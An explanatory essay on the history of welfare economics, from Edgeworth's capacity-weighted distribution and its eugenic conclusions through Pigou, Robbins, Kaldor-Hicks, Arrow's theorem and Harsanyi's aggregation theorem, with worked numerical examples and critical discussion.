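In the simpler case, Ann has the advantage in both respects. She gets 2√m units of happiness from £m, Bo gets √m, and they have £100 to share. Edgeworth's method is to hand out the money in small portions, each to the person who gains most from it. The first pound would add 2 units to Ann's happiness and 1 to Bo's, so Ann gets it. A second pound would add only 0.83 to hers, so Bo gets the next one. Ann then gets five more pounds before Bo gets another. With ever smaller portions, the final division is one where a little more money would add the same amount to either person's happiness. If Ann has £a and Bo has £b, an extra pound adds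 about 1/√a for her and 1/(2√b) for him. These are equal when a = 4b, so Ann should have £80 and Bo £20.

| Aim | Ann's and Bo's shares (£) | Ann's happiness | Bo's happiness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 80, 20 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 22.4 |
| Equal shares | 50, 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| Equal happiness | 20, 80 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

Moving from equal shares to those that give the largest total raises total happiness by about 5 per cent but cuts Bo's by over a third. Making the two equally happy would mean reversing those unequal shares and giving up a fifth of the largest total. Edgeworth used this kind of reasoning against Sidgwick, who thought an equal distribution of happiness desirable, though not necessarily an equal distribution of its means. Edgeworth argued that anyone who aims at the greatest total must distribute happiness and its means either both equally or both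 unequally.

The 80 to 20 split depends on both equal weighting per unit of happiness and unequal capacity. If Ann and Bo had equal capacities, equal shares would give the largest total. Equal shares also give the largest total if we normalise each person's happiness to run from 0 with no money to 1 with the whole £100, because Ann's 2√m and Bo's √m then both become √m/10 and her greater capacity no longer counts.

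How unequal the shares should be depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls. If happiness grew with the logarithm of money instead of its square root, and Ann still got twice as much happiness as Bo from the same sum, the best division would be only two to one. With square roots and ten times Bo's capacity, Ann would get £99 of the £100. She would be a small version of what Robert Nozick later called a "utility monster". Edgeworth thought that severe deprivation limited the inequality. If having nothing brings infinite pain, the best division approaches equality as the total shrinks, so that "in famine the distribution even between unequals is equality".

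### From capacity to class, sex and breeding

Edgeworth's general rule was that "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means and more pleasure". This follows from his premises, but nobody can tell from the calculation which people resemble Ann and which resemble Bo, and Edgeworth had very little evidence about that. He called capacity for pleasure "an essential attribute of civilisation" and thought it generally rose with evolution. He also argued that if the higher pleasures are on the whole the most pleasurable, the people most apt to enjoy them tend to have the greatest capacity for pleasure. This does not follow without some way to check how strongly other people feel the pleasures they prefer, a question Sidgwick had raised about Plato's philosopher.

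Edgeworth then used supposed differences of capacity to explain the privileges of birth, of talent, of the male sex and of "civilised above savage". He regarded the fit between these privileges and his theory as evidence for utilitarianism. This fit was to be expected, because he had taken the differences from the same opinions that supported the privileges. He even conceded that those opinions might be false about women.

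The theory does not fit the privileges very well. Edgeworth concluded, by the same reasoning he applied to money, that the people most capable of work should do so much more of it that they end up more tired than everyone else. He also assumed that people with a greater capacity for work generally have a greater capacity for pleasure, which would imply that the people with the most money should also be the most tired. Edgeworth avoided this conclusion by suggesting that the lower classes did the work of which they "seemed most capable", while the work of the higher classes was different in kind.

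He also drew conclusions about votes and about population:

- Mill had proposed extra votes for educated people, as better judges. Edgeworth thought utilitarians might well prefer to give them for capacity for happiness too.
- He concluded that, for the sake of later generations, people above some level of capacity should have as many children as possible, and people below it none. To soften this for those excluded, he mentioned emigration and Francis Galton's idea of celibate monasteries.

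The case for extra votes is weak even if Ann really has twice Bo's capacity. Once she has £80 and he has £20, another pound would add about 0.11 units to either person's happiness, so they have equal stakes in a vote on a small tax that costs them both the same. On other questions, the stakes depend on what is being decided, and Bo may easily have more to lose if a hospital closes.

The breeding rule requires much more than the rule about money. Capacity would have to be hereditary and measurable, and replacing parents with more capable ones would have to benefit every later generation. Edgeworth introduced the last of these as a postulate. He warned that giving up present happiness for later generations would require "the highest scientific certainty and political security", and by that standard he had no case for putting the rule into practice.

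Jevons reviewed the book in 1881. According to Guidi, Jevons summarised the argument for inequality without objecting that the calculation relied on comparisons he had declared impossible.

### The replies of Bentham, Thompson and Pigou

Bentham had presumed equal capacities because nobody could measure the differences. The presumption can be good policy even if it is false. Suppose we know that either Ann or Bo gets twice as much happiness from money as the other, but not which. If we give £80 to Ann, total happiness is 22.4 if we guessed right and 17.9 if we guessed wrong, for an average of 20.1. Equal shares give 21.2 in both cases. Weak evidence justifies only a small departure from equality. Someone who is 60 per cent sure that Ann has the greater capacity should give her about £57. So the case for large inequalities requires good evidence about individuals, which Edgeworth did not have.

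William Thompson, an Irish socialist who wrote an *Inquiry into the Distribution of Wealth* (1824), had argued that differences in capacity were artificial and came from education. Edgeworth replied, far too confidently, that hardly anyone would still maintain this "in face of what is known about heredity". His better reply was that even if education creates the differences, this justifies giving everyone the same amount of it only if each further pound spent on a person's education improves him less than the one before.

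But Thompson's point still undermines the way Edgeworth used his result. The 80 to 20 division depends on both capacities being fixed. Suppose Bo gets less from money only because he never learned to read, and £10 of schooling would raise his capacity to Ann's. If we spend the £10 and divide the remaining £90 equally, the total is 26.8, compared with 22.4 under the 80 to 20 division. Treating Bo's low capacity as a reason to give him less could therefore preserve the condition that keeps the total down.

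The Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou made the case for redistribution in *Wealth and Welfare* (1912) and restated it in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Guidi reports that in the earlier book Pigou assumed people have an "equal temperament". If there are only two people, a transfer from the richer to the poorer must then increase total satisfaction, because it satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. For larger groups, Pigou claimed only that reducing inequality, measured by the mean square deviation from the average income, *probably* increases satisfaction. He was right to be cautious, because a distribution can be less unequal by that measure and still produce less happiness. Incomes of £0, £45 and £45 are less unequal than £14, £14 and £62, but if each person's happiness is the square root of their income, total happiness is 13.4 in the first case and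 15.4 in the second.

Pigou accepted Edgeworth's logic that if the rich were rich because they had a greater capacity for happiness, their wealth would be justified as a means to the largest total. He denied that this explained existing inequalities, which he thought owed much more to social and historical accidents, and he held that education could improve people's capacities. His argument therefore does not require people to have equal temperaments. If the £80 is as likely to belong to the less capable person as to the more capable one, the average total is again 20.1, and equalising incomes raises it to 21.2.

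Pigou disagreed with the eugenicists, who thought that only inherited qualities mattered in the long run. He replied that "environments, in short, as well as people, have children", because the ideas that one generation accepts shape the conditions in which the next grows up. He also denied that helping the poor would necessarily weaken the population. People whose weakness is accidental may have strong children, and better conditions keep healthy people from becoming weak. He still thought eugenics could be justified for extreme cases such as insanity, although he agreed that nobody could measure most differences in capacity.

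Pigou's conclusion holds only with "other things unaltered". Suppose that Ann and Bo have equal capacities, and that £m gives each of them √m units of happiness. If she has £80 and he has £20, their total happiness is 13.4, and equal shares would raise it to 14.1. But if the transfer discourages work and shrinks their joint income to £90, equal shares give only 13.4, and the whole gain is lost. Pigou also needed to compare the intensity of a rich man's wants with that of a poor man's, which Jevons had seen no means of doing.

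## The economists' rejection of interpersonal comparison, 1906 to 1951

Pigou's case for redistribution needed a unit of satisfaction common to rich and poor, but some economists had begun to give up such units before he wrote. In his *Manual of Political Economy* (1906), the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto showed that the theory of prices needs only the order of each person's preferences, not a unit of pleasure even for one person. Over the next forty-five years, many economists tried to judge policies using only these orders.

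### Demand without a unit

Suppose Ann has £12 to spend on bread at £1 a loaf and tea at £2 a packet, and her utility is the number of loaves multiplied by the number of packets. Six loaves and three packets give her 18. Eight loaves and two packets give her 16, and so do four of each, so she buys the first basket. If we square these numbers, they become 324, 256 and 256, and she still buys the first basket. Any change that keeps the numbers in the same order leaves her purchases the same at all prices and incomes. Nobody can tell from her shopping which set of numbers is right, and Pareto treated them as a mere index of what she prefers.

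Ann's purchases do show how many loaves she would give up for a little more tea. At the basket she chose, tea adds to her utility twice as fast as bread, matching the ratio of their prices. Squaring the utility numbers multiplies both rates by 36, so their ratio is still two. The British economists John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt the theory of demand on such ratios in 1934.

An ordinal theory cannot support Pigou's law of diminishing marginal utility, even for one person. If Bo's utility from £m is √m, his second £50 adds less utility than his first; if it is m², the second adds three times as much. Both functions rank more money above less, so an ordinal theory gives no reason to choose between them.

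None of this shows that units of welfare do not exist. Race officials can award medals from the finishing order alone, but the runners still have times. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepts that economists can derive demand curves without comparing people's cardinal utilities, but argues that they need such comparisons for questions of distribution. Pigou wrote in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951) that people sometimes desire things that then fail to satisfy them. A theory based on choices describes what people want, so measuring their satisfaction may require a unit that does not help predict what they buy.

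The ordinal theory left only Pareto's standard for judging policies, under which a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Oskar Lange (1942) expressed this with lists of utilities, where one list is greater than another if at least one entry is larger and none is smaller. If Ann and Bo have utilities of 10 and 3 in one option and 4 and 8 in another, neither list is greater, so the standard does not rank the two options. Even under extreme inequality, where Ann owns everything, a transfer to Bo does not count as an improvement if it makes her worse off.

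### Robbins's argument

Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, attacked the standard argument for redistribution in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). Its defenders, like Pigou, inferred from the law of diminishing marginal utility that a further pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one. Robbins objected that the law concerns only how one person ranks the uses of his own goods, so it cannot show how his satisfaction compares with anybody else's.

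Robbins argued that if we disagree about whether A prefers n to m, we can ask A or watch what he does. We have no such test if we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. Each may claim to get more from his last pound, and neither can look into the other's mind. Testing their blood would not settle the question either, Robbins wrote, because it "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction".

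Robbins knew that people compare satisfactions every day. He thought these comparisons rested on convention, because the assumptions behind them differ between times and places. Western democracies assume for tax purposes that people in similar circumstances can get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, much as courts assume that people are equally responsible for their acts. If someone from another civilisation claimed that his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as a lower caste, Robbins wrote, we could call the claim hateful, but "we could not refute him".

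Robbins explained where this example came from in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility: A Comment* (1938), a reply to the Oxford economist Roy Harrod. He remembered reading about an Indian official who tried to explain Bentham's system to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that it could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he could think of no demonstration that would settle his disagreement with him.

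He nevertheless went on assuming equal capacity. An article on Mises Wire points out that, unlike the Austrian economists who cite him as an ally, Robbins did not dismiss comparisons as meaningless. He described his politics as "provisional utilitarianism", which meant counting each man as one and asking which policy would bring the most happiness. Political calculations that did not treat people as if they were equal were, he thought, usually "morally revolting". What he rejected was the claim that economics had proved the assumption. In a footnote to the *Essay* he wrote that being told he was only as capable of satisfaction as his neighbour filled him with "unutterable fury", though he would happily accept it as a convenient assumption. (In the second edition, of 1935, the fury became "indignation".)

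### What Robbins doubted

Robbins argued that interpersonal comparisons are value judgments because nobody can verify them. He must still have thought them meaningful, because he wrote in the *Essay* that "in our hearts we do not believe that men are equally capable of satisfaction", and a person can only disbelieve a claim that has meaning.

The Austrian school economist Murray Rothbard argued in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956) that without a unit of utility, "equal capacity" is not even a meaningful ethical assumption. If Rothbard was right, Robbins's provisional utilitarianism is meaningless too. But the lack of an agreed unit shows only that we cannot measure a difference between people. Concluding that there is no difference requires assuming that a claim is meaningless unless someone can check it, which would also make most claims about what Caesar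 felt as he died meaningless.

Robbins is more convincing about verification, at least for claims as precise as the Brahmin's. If the Brahmin feels every pleasure and pain ten times as strongly as other people, his choices will look just like theirs, as Jevons had noticed. But a claim we cannot refute may still be much less likely than its denial. The Brahmin and the untouchable have the same kind of nerves, and both cry out when they burn their hands. A tenfold difference would need a cause, and the Brahmin offers none. Pigou argued similarly in 1951 that large groups of people from the same country turn out to be much alike on average wherever we can test them, so they are probably also alike in their capacity for satisfaction. This does not prove that any two individuals have the same capacity, but a tax law doesn't require such proof.

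*10 remarks on the foundations of welfare economics* (2021) describes Robbins's scepticism as "a species of solipsism", the view that one can know only one's own mind. This is an exaggeration, since Robbins never doubted that his baker had satisfactions. But he could only have inferred them from what the baker said and did, and it is odd to accept that evidence for the existence of a satisfaction but reject it entirely for its size. His point about varying conventions is also weak, because people can disagree about something that has a correct answer, as they have about the age of the earth.

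A claim is not a value judgment just because nobody can verify it. Historians who estimate the population of an ancient city often multiply the number of houses by a conventional household size, which is uncertain but is not a moral opinion. Robbins blurred the distinction further when he revised his book. In the first edition he denied that we believe men equally *capable* of satisfaction, and in the second he denied that we regard their satisfactions from similar means as equally *valuable*. The first claim concerns how much people feel and the second how much their feelings should count, so the Brahmin could be right about his capacity for satisfaction and still have no claim to a larger income.

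Robbins himself separated the two questions in another argument, which is sound. Even if economists proved that a policy increased total satisfaction, it would not follow that a government should adopt it, because someone would first have to show that governments should increase total satisfaction. This holds however well we can compare people's satisfaction. The ethical judgment can therefore come after the comparison and need not be part of it.

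In *The Economics of Control* (1944), Abba Lerner proved that an equal division of income maximises probable total satisfaction when we cannot compare people's satisfactions directly. Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called the proof "interesting and elegant". It generalises the earlier calculation in which giving £80 to Ann or Bo on a guess did worse on average than giving each £50. Lerner's proof answers Robbins's doubt but not Rothbard's, because it assumes that there is a total to maximise. It also assumes that we have no idea who has the greater capacity for satisfaction, which the Brahmin would deny.

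### Could the winners compensate the losers?

Harrod had pointed out how much economists would lose if they followed Robbins. When Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, in 1846, consumers gained from cheaper bread and landlords lost rent. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Harrod argued that one could say the community gained overall only by treating the people affected as equal in some sense. Hicks saw the same danger, and wrote in a 1939 article that without other foundations the theory of economic welfare would be only "the development of an interesting ethical postulate", which was all that Robbins allowed it to be.

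In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor, a colleague of Robbins, argued that economists could recommend repealing the Corn Laws without comparing anybody's satisfaction. The government could tax the people who gained from cheaper bread and compensate the landlords, so that nobody lost and some people still gained. Kaldor thought whether the landlords should actually get the money was a political question, on which economists had no special authority. Hicks developed the argument. Under the resulting test, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off.

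If the winners do pay, nobody loses and the change meets Pareto's standard, so the new test matters only when they do not pay. Suppose a project is worth $100 to Ann, whose income is $200,000, and costs Bo, whose income is $20,000, the equivalent of $60. Ann could pay Bo $80, which would leave them both $20 ahead, so the project passes the test. Now suppose that she pays nothing, and that each person's utility is the natural logarithm of his or her income.

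| | Ann | Bo |
|---|---|---|
| Income before | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Gain or loss in money | +$100 | −$60 |
| Gain or loss in utility | +0.0005 | −0.0030 |

Bo's loss of utility is about six times Ann's gain. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar adds 1/m to the utility of someone with an income of $m, so a dollar matters ten times as much to Bo as to Ann. Her gain would have to be about $600 to match his loss, but the project passes the test once her gain exceeds $60. A project worth $60 to Bo that cost Ann $100 would fail the test, although his gain in utility would be about six times her loss.

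To recover the dollar amounts from the changes in utility, we have to multiply each person's change by his or her income. Adding up dollars therefore gives a unit of Ann's utility ten times the weight of a unit of Bo's. The test gives equal weight to equal amounts of welfare only if a dollar adds the same welfare for everyone. Kaldor and Hicks did not choose these weights, but anyone who calls the project an improvement on the strength of the dollar total is using them. (Some governments now correct for them by giving more weight to the gains and losses of poorer people.)

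The calculation with logarithms relies on the kind of comparison Robbins ruled out, because it assumes that Ann and Bo would have the same utility at the same income. An ordinalist could object to that. But without some assumption of this kind, nobody can say that Ann's $100 outweighs Bo's $60 either, only that the project increases the total amount people are willing to pay.

Hicks offered a better defence in 1941. He thought that if a society applied the test to many projects, almost everyone would probably be better off, because the losers from one project would gain from others. This is plausible when gains and losses fall at random. But people with more money can offer more for what they want, so the test consistently favours them.

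Tibor Scitovsky found a different fault in 1941. A change and its reversal can both pass the test. Suppose that under a tariff Ann has two loaves and Bo has one bottle of wine, while under free trade Ann has one loaf and Bo has two bottles. Both prefer one loaf and one bottle to two of either. Adopting free trade passes the test because Bo could then give Ann a bottle. She would prefer her loaf and bottle to the two loaves she had under the tariff, and he would still have one bottle. But bringing back the tariff would then pass too, because Ann could give Bo a loaf. He would prefer his loaf and bottle to the two bottles he had under free trade, and she would still have one loaf.

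Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. This removes the contradiction but does not change the weights. Reversing Ann and Bo's project would save Bo $60 and cost Ann $100, so Bo could not compensate Ann, and the project also passes Scitovsky's test.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1938 the American economist Abram Bergson suggested that economists could start from an explicit ranking of social states and take its value judgments from whoever was making the decision. Kenneth Arrow asked whether a society could instead derive the ranking from its members' preferences. He published his answer in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) and in the book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951).

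Dourado, discussing the article, explains that the difficulty already appears in majority voting. Suppose Ann ranks three options in the order x, y, z, Bo in the order y, z, x, and Cal in the order z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. The majority's preferences are therefore circular and don't produce a ranking.

Arrow proved that the problem is not confined to majority voting. He considered rules that turn everyone's rankings into one social ranking, which has to cover all the options and contain no circles. In the version of the theorem that most textbooks use, the rule must also meet these conditions:

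- **Unrestricted domain:** it works whatever rankings people have.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** society's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no one person whose strict preferences society always follows, whatever the others want.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all four. (This is the version of the book's 1963 edition. In 1951 Arrow used two other conditions in place of weak Pareto.)

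The proof depends on showing that a group with the power to decide one pair of options can decide every pair. Suppose a group gets its way on x over y even when everyone else disagrees. Let its members rank four options in the order a, x, y, b, while everyone else puts a above x and y above both x and b. Society ranks a above x and y above b, because everyone does, and x above y, because the group gets its way. For its ranking to be consistent, society must also rank a above b. The others could have ranked a and b either way, so by independence the group always gets its way on a over b. Similar steps extend this power to every pair of options.

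The rest of the proof makes the group smaller. By weak Pareto, everyone together always gets their way. Any group of two or more people that always gets its way can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part has Ann's ranking above, the second has Bo's, and everyone outside the group has Cal's. Society ranks y above z, because the whole group does. If society also ranks y above x, the second part has got its way against everyone else. If not, society must rank x above z, and the first part has got its way against everyone else. One of the parts therefore always gets its way, as the whole group did. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single person, who is a dictator.

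### Where the theorem excludes comparisons

Arrow excluded comparisons of welfare before he stated any of the conditions, because his rules use only people's rankings. Suppose x gives Ann a slightly better cup of tea and y saves Bo from a broken leg. Now suppose instead that x saves Ann from a broken leg and y gives Bo slightly better tea. In both cases Ann prefers x and Bo prefers y, so a rule that uses only their rankings must rank x and y the same way both times, although nearly everyone would say that preventing the broken leg should take priority.

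Independence closes a loophole that the Borda count illustrates. This voting method gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second place and none for third. In both rows below, Ann prefers x to y and Bo prefers y to x, and only the position of z changes.

| Ann's ranking | Bo's ranking | Points for x, y, z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, z, y | y, x, z | 3, 2, 1 | x |
| x, y, z | y, z, x | 2, 3, 1 | y |

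In the first row, Ann ranks z between x and y but Bo does not, and the Borda count in effect treats this as a sign that she cares more than he does about the choice between x and y. It counts one place in her ranking for as much as one place in his, which is a crude comparison of units that the independence condition rules out.

Arrow gave a good reason to want a condition like independence. If a candidate dies after an election, the ranking of the remaining candidates should not change. Ranking options by the sum of comparable utilities also meets this requirement. In the earlier example, Ann's and Bo's utilities add up to 13 for x and 12 for y, so x ranks above y whatever happens to z. If utilities are comparable, we can therefore ignore z and still consider how much Ann and Bo have at stake. Arrow's independence condition is stricter because it also excludes all information about x and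 y except how each person ranks them.

Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that logical positivism, which tied the meaning of statements to ways of verifying them, led Arrow to impose independence. He argues that it also encouraged economists to read the theorem as a disturbing paradox, so that many gave up on the theory of social welfare. His argument is more convincing about the paradox than about independence, since the example of the dead candidate has nothing to do with positivism. *Solomonic judgment vs sophists economists and calculators* suggests reading the theorem as evidence that preference orderings alone provide too little information to judge social welfare, a view that Amartya Sen developed in detail from 1970. On this reading, the theorem still limits what elections can do, because most ballots record at best an order, but it does not rule out a reasonable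 choice between x and y by someone who knows about the broken leg.

Arrow later took comparisons more seriously. In *Extended Sympathy and the Possibility of Social Choice* (1978), he discussed judgments such as "it is better to be Ann in situation x than Bo in situation y". These judgments compare levels of welfare between people, which he had excluded in 1951.

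## Harsanyi's two arguments for adding utilities, and the objections to them, 1953 to 2024

Arrow had asked what a society can do with rankings alone. In papers from 1953 and 1955, John Harsanyi also used people's preferences between gambles. He argued that anyone who ranks risky options consistently on behalf of a society has to add up utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Bentham told his readers to sum everyone's pleasures and pains but never justified summing in particular. Harsanyi claimed to provide that justification.

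### Utilities from gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's cardinal scale rests on four assumptions about a person's preferences, here Ann's.

- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if she likes a at least as much as b, and b at least as much as c, she likes a at least as much as c.
- **Independence:** if she prefers a to b, she still prefers a when both gambles are diluted with the same chance of some third thing.
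- **Continuity:** if she prefers a to b and b to c, some mixture of a and c is better than b, and some other mixture is worse.

With home at 0 and the sea at 1, the mountains are 0.7 on Ann's scale, because she likes them as much as a 70 per cent chance of the sea. Suppose she likes a week in the city as much as a 40 per cent chance of the sea, and is offered a coin toss between the mountains and the city. By independence, she likes the coin toss just as much if each trip is swapped for the ticket she likes equally well. She then has a 55 per cent chance of the sea, halfway between 70 and 40, so the coin toss has a utility of 0.55. The same swap works for any gamble, so a gamble's utility is its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

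Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain the scale this way in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* and extend it beyond its end points. If Ann likes the sea exactly as much as a 50 per cent chance of a safari and a 50 per cent chance of staying home, the safari has a utility of 2.

Harsanyi shows that one difference on this scale is larger than another exactly when the person prefers one particular coin toss to another. For Ann, the step from home to the mountains is larger than the step from the mountains to the sea, which means that she would rather have the mountains for certain than toss a coin between the sea and home. But all her tickets are for her own holidays, so she never weighs a chance of her week by the sea against a chance of Bo's. Their scales therefore have no common unit, even if both run from 0 to 1.

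### The impartial observer

In 1953 Harsanyi proposed that people judge policies morally when they choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society, with that person's tastes as well as his or her income. An observer in this position faces a gamble. If she obeys the four assumptions, she picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Each of the n people has a probability of 1/n, so this is the average

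W(x) = (1/n) × [V(x, 1) + … + V(x, n)],

where V(x, i) is the utility she attaches to being person i in situation x. As long as the population is fixed, the average and the total rank all policies alike.

If the observer accepts the numbers used earlier, 10 for Ann and 3 for Bo in option x, and 4 and 8 in option y, she picks x, which averages 6.5 against 6 for y. Rawls later imagined a similar choice behind a "veil of ignorance", but argued for maximin, under which she would pick y because its lowest number is higher. Maximin is an extreme rule for choosing under uncertainty, because it would make the observer refuse any gain for everyone else, however large, that left the lowest position even slightly lower.

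One can accept expected utility theory and still doubt that this gamble is a good model of morality. Suppose a policy makes nine people in ten much better off and ruins the tenth. The observer might accept a 10 per cent risk of ruin for herself, but it does not follow that she may ruin someone who never agreed to the gamble. Greaves cites John Roemer among the critics who doubt that what is best overall is whatever a self-interested person would choose if she did not know who she would be.

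V contains the comparison between people. Harsanyi required the observer to accept each person's own preferences, so when she imagines being Bo, she must rank gambles over Bo's situations as he does. Her utility for being Bo is then his utility multiplied by some positive number, plus a constant. The constant doesn't affect her choice, because she has the same chance of being Bo whatever she chooses, but the multiplier can. If she doubles Bo's numbers, she picks y, which now averages 10 against 8. Harsanyi called these multipliers conversion ratios, and the equal chance of being anyone does not determine them.

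### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's other argument does not require anyone to imagine being someone else. He began *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) by conceding that the old idea of social welfare, as a sum of measurable and comparable utilities, had not withstood the criticism of Pareto's school. He then derived a sum from three premises:

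- Each person's ranking of gambles, from better to worse for that person, obeys the four assumptions.
- The moral ranking of gambles, from better to worse overall, obeys them too.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the *ex ante* Pareto principle, so called because it applies before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.)

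Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that needs very little mathematics. Suppose Ann and Bo both like the sea best and home least. Let the moral utility be 1 if both go to the sea, 0 if both stay at home, w if only Ann goes to the sea, and v if only Bo does.

Suppose Ann goes to the mountains and Bo stays at home. For Ann this is as good as a 70 per cent chance of the sea, and Bo is equally well off either way. By the Pareto principle the two options are then equally good overall, so the moral utility of Ann going to the mountains is 0.7w. Similarly, if Bo goes to the city, which is 0.6 on his scale, and Ann stays at home, the moral utility is 0.6v.

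To find the moral utility t of sending Ann to the mountains *and* Bo to the city, compare two ways of using a coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann to the mountains, Bo to the city | Both at home |
| One or the other | Ann to the mountains, Bo at home | Ann at home, Bo to the city |

Either way, each person has a 50 per cent chance of his or her trip. The two plans are therefore equally good for Ann and equally good for Bo, and by the Pareto principle equally good overall. The expected moral utility is t/2 for going together and (0.7w + 0.6v)/2 for the other plan, so t = 0.7w + 0.6v. The same reasoning covers other outcomes and larger groups. The general result is a weighted sum,

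W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ = Σ wᵢuᵢ,

where uᵢ is the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility of person i and wᵢ is a positive weight.

Someone who values equality for its own sake has a reason to reject the step with the coins. If Ann and Bo travel together or not at all, they end up equal, whereas the other plan is certain to leave one of them behind. The first plan may therefore be better overall, even though it is no better for either of them before the toss.

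Peter Diamond raised another difficulty in 1967. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces a line of criticism from him to Sen. Suppose there is only one ticket, and giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bo. Independence implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann, although many people would find the toss fairer. In the title of a 1975 reply, Harsanyi asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". A defender of independence could say that a ticket won in a fair draw is a different outcome from a ticket handed over as a favour. Preferring the toss is then consistent with independence, but it violates the Pareto principle unless the fairness is good for Ann or Bo.

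The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Ann and Bo may both want to bet their savings on tomorrow's weather, because she is sure of rain and he is sure of sunshine. Their agreement is a poor reason to think the bet is good overall. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* adds that we often face uncertainty without any idea of the probabilities, so Harsanyi's theory may require more information than anyone can get.

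### What the weights mean

Ann's and Bo's preferences don't determine w and v. These numbers measure how good it is overall to give one of them the best outcome and the other the worst, and the moral ranking must already include that judgment. The Brahmin in Robbins's story could accept all three premises and still give himself ten times the weight of the untouchable.

The weights also have no meaning until someone fixes the unit of each person's scale. The table uses the same options x and y as before, with Ann's utilities at 10 and 4.

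| Bo's utilities in x, y | Weights for Ann, Bo | Weighted sum in x, y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8 | 1, 1 | 13, 12 | x |
| 6, 16 | 1, ½ | 13, 12 | x |
| 6, 16 | 1, 1 | 16, 20 | y |

Doubling Bo's utilities and halving his weight leaves the ranking unchanged. We can therefore always choose units that make the weights equal, which is why Gustafsson and Kowalczyk write the result as a plain sum. But an unweighted sum doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because even the Brahmin's ranking becomes one if we measure his utility in units a tenth of the size.

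It is harder to get equal weights by adding an assumption like "also everyone is equal" than *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* suggests. The obvious assumption to add is anonymity, which rules out favouring Ann because she is Ann. Anonymity forces the weights to be equal, but only on whatever scales we happen to choose, as in the first and last rows of the table. It gives equal weight per unit of welfare only if a unit on Ann's scale already represents as much welfare as a unit on Bo's. (A rule such as normalisation would also fix the scales, but it needs its own defence.) Greaves, who defends Harsanyi on other points, accepts that he established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

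The philosopher John Broome has suggested that ethical judgments help to determine the units in which people's good is measured. On this view, judging that Ann's benefit counts for more than Bo's is part of what makes it the larger benefit, so the total of people's good equals the general good by definition. Nebel quotes this view but prefers to think there is some independent way of comparing people. The objection to Broome is that a society can overestimate how much the Brahmin feels, or judge his feelings correctly but give them too much weight, and on Broome's view these are the same mistake.

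### Does the theorem add up welfare?

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark object that even if Ann's and Bo's units are comparable, the numbers in the sum may not measure welfare. Suppose we could measure Ann's welfare without looking at her choices between gambles. She is cautious, so she prefers 4 units for certain to a coin toss between 10 units and none, although the toss gives her 5 on average. Her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility might then be the square root of her welfare, which gives 2 for the certain option and an expected utility of about 1.6 for the toss.

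If Bo is equally cautious and the weights are equal, the theorem implies adding the square roots, so 4 units each ranks above 10 for Ann and nothing for Bo. A utilitarian would choose the second option because its total is 10 rather than 8. The theorem's premises can thus lead to a rule that gives priority to people who have less. Sen concluded that the result "does not yield utilitarianism as such".

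Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, distinguish this from a related point of Weymark's. The theorem starts from preferences, which only rank gambles, and expected utility is just one convenient way to represent that ranking. If we replaced everyone's utilities with their squares, the new numbers would represent the same preferences, but a weighted sum of them would no longer represent the moral ranking.

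Harsanyi answered that Sen wanted to choose policies just as a utilitarian would while refusing to call these utilities welfare, which he called an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". He had a point about practice, since anyone who accepts the premises must choose policies by a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, whatever we call them. But he assumed that a utilitarian would choose the same policies, which is false when people are cautious, like Ann and Bo.

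Greaves offers a better defence. Checking whether von Neumann-Morgenstern utility correctly measures welfare requires another scale to compare it with, and she argues that before the 1940s the word "well-being" did not clearly refer to any one scale. She compares this to a delivery of cubic packages. Everyone can see which of two packages is bigger, but no one can say whether a package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide until someone decides whether "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. On this view, Harsanyi made the vague idea of welfare precise in one permissible way, and his dispute with Sen is a minor one about words.

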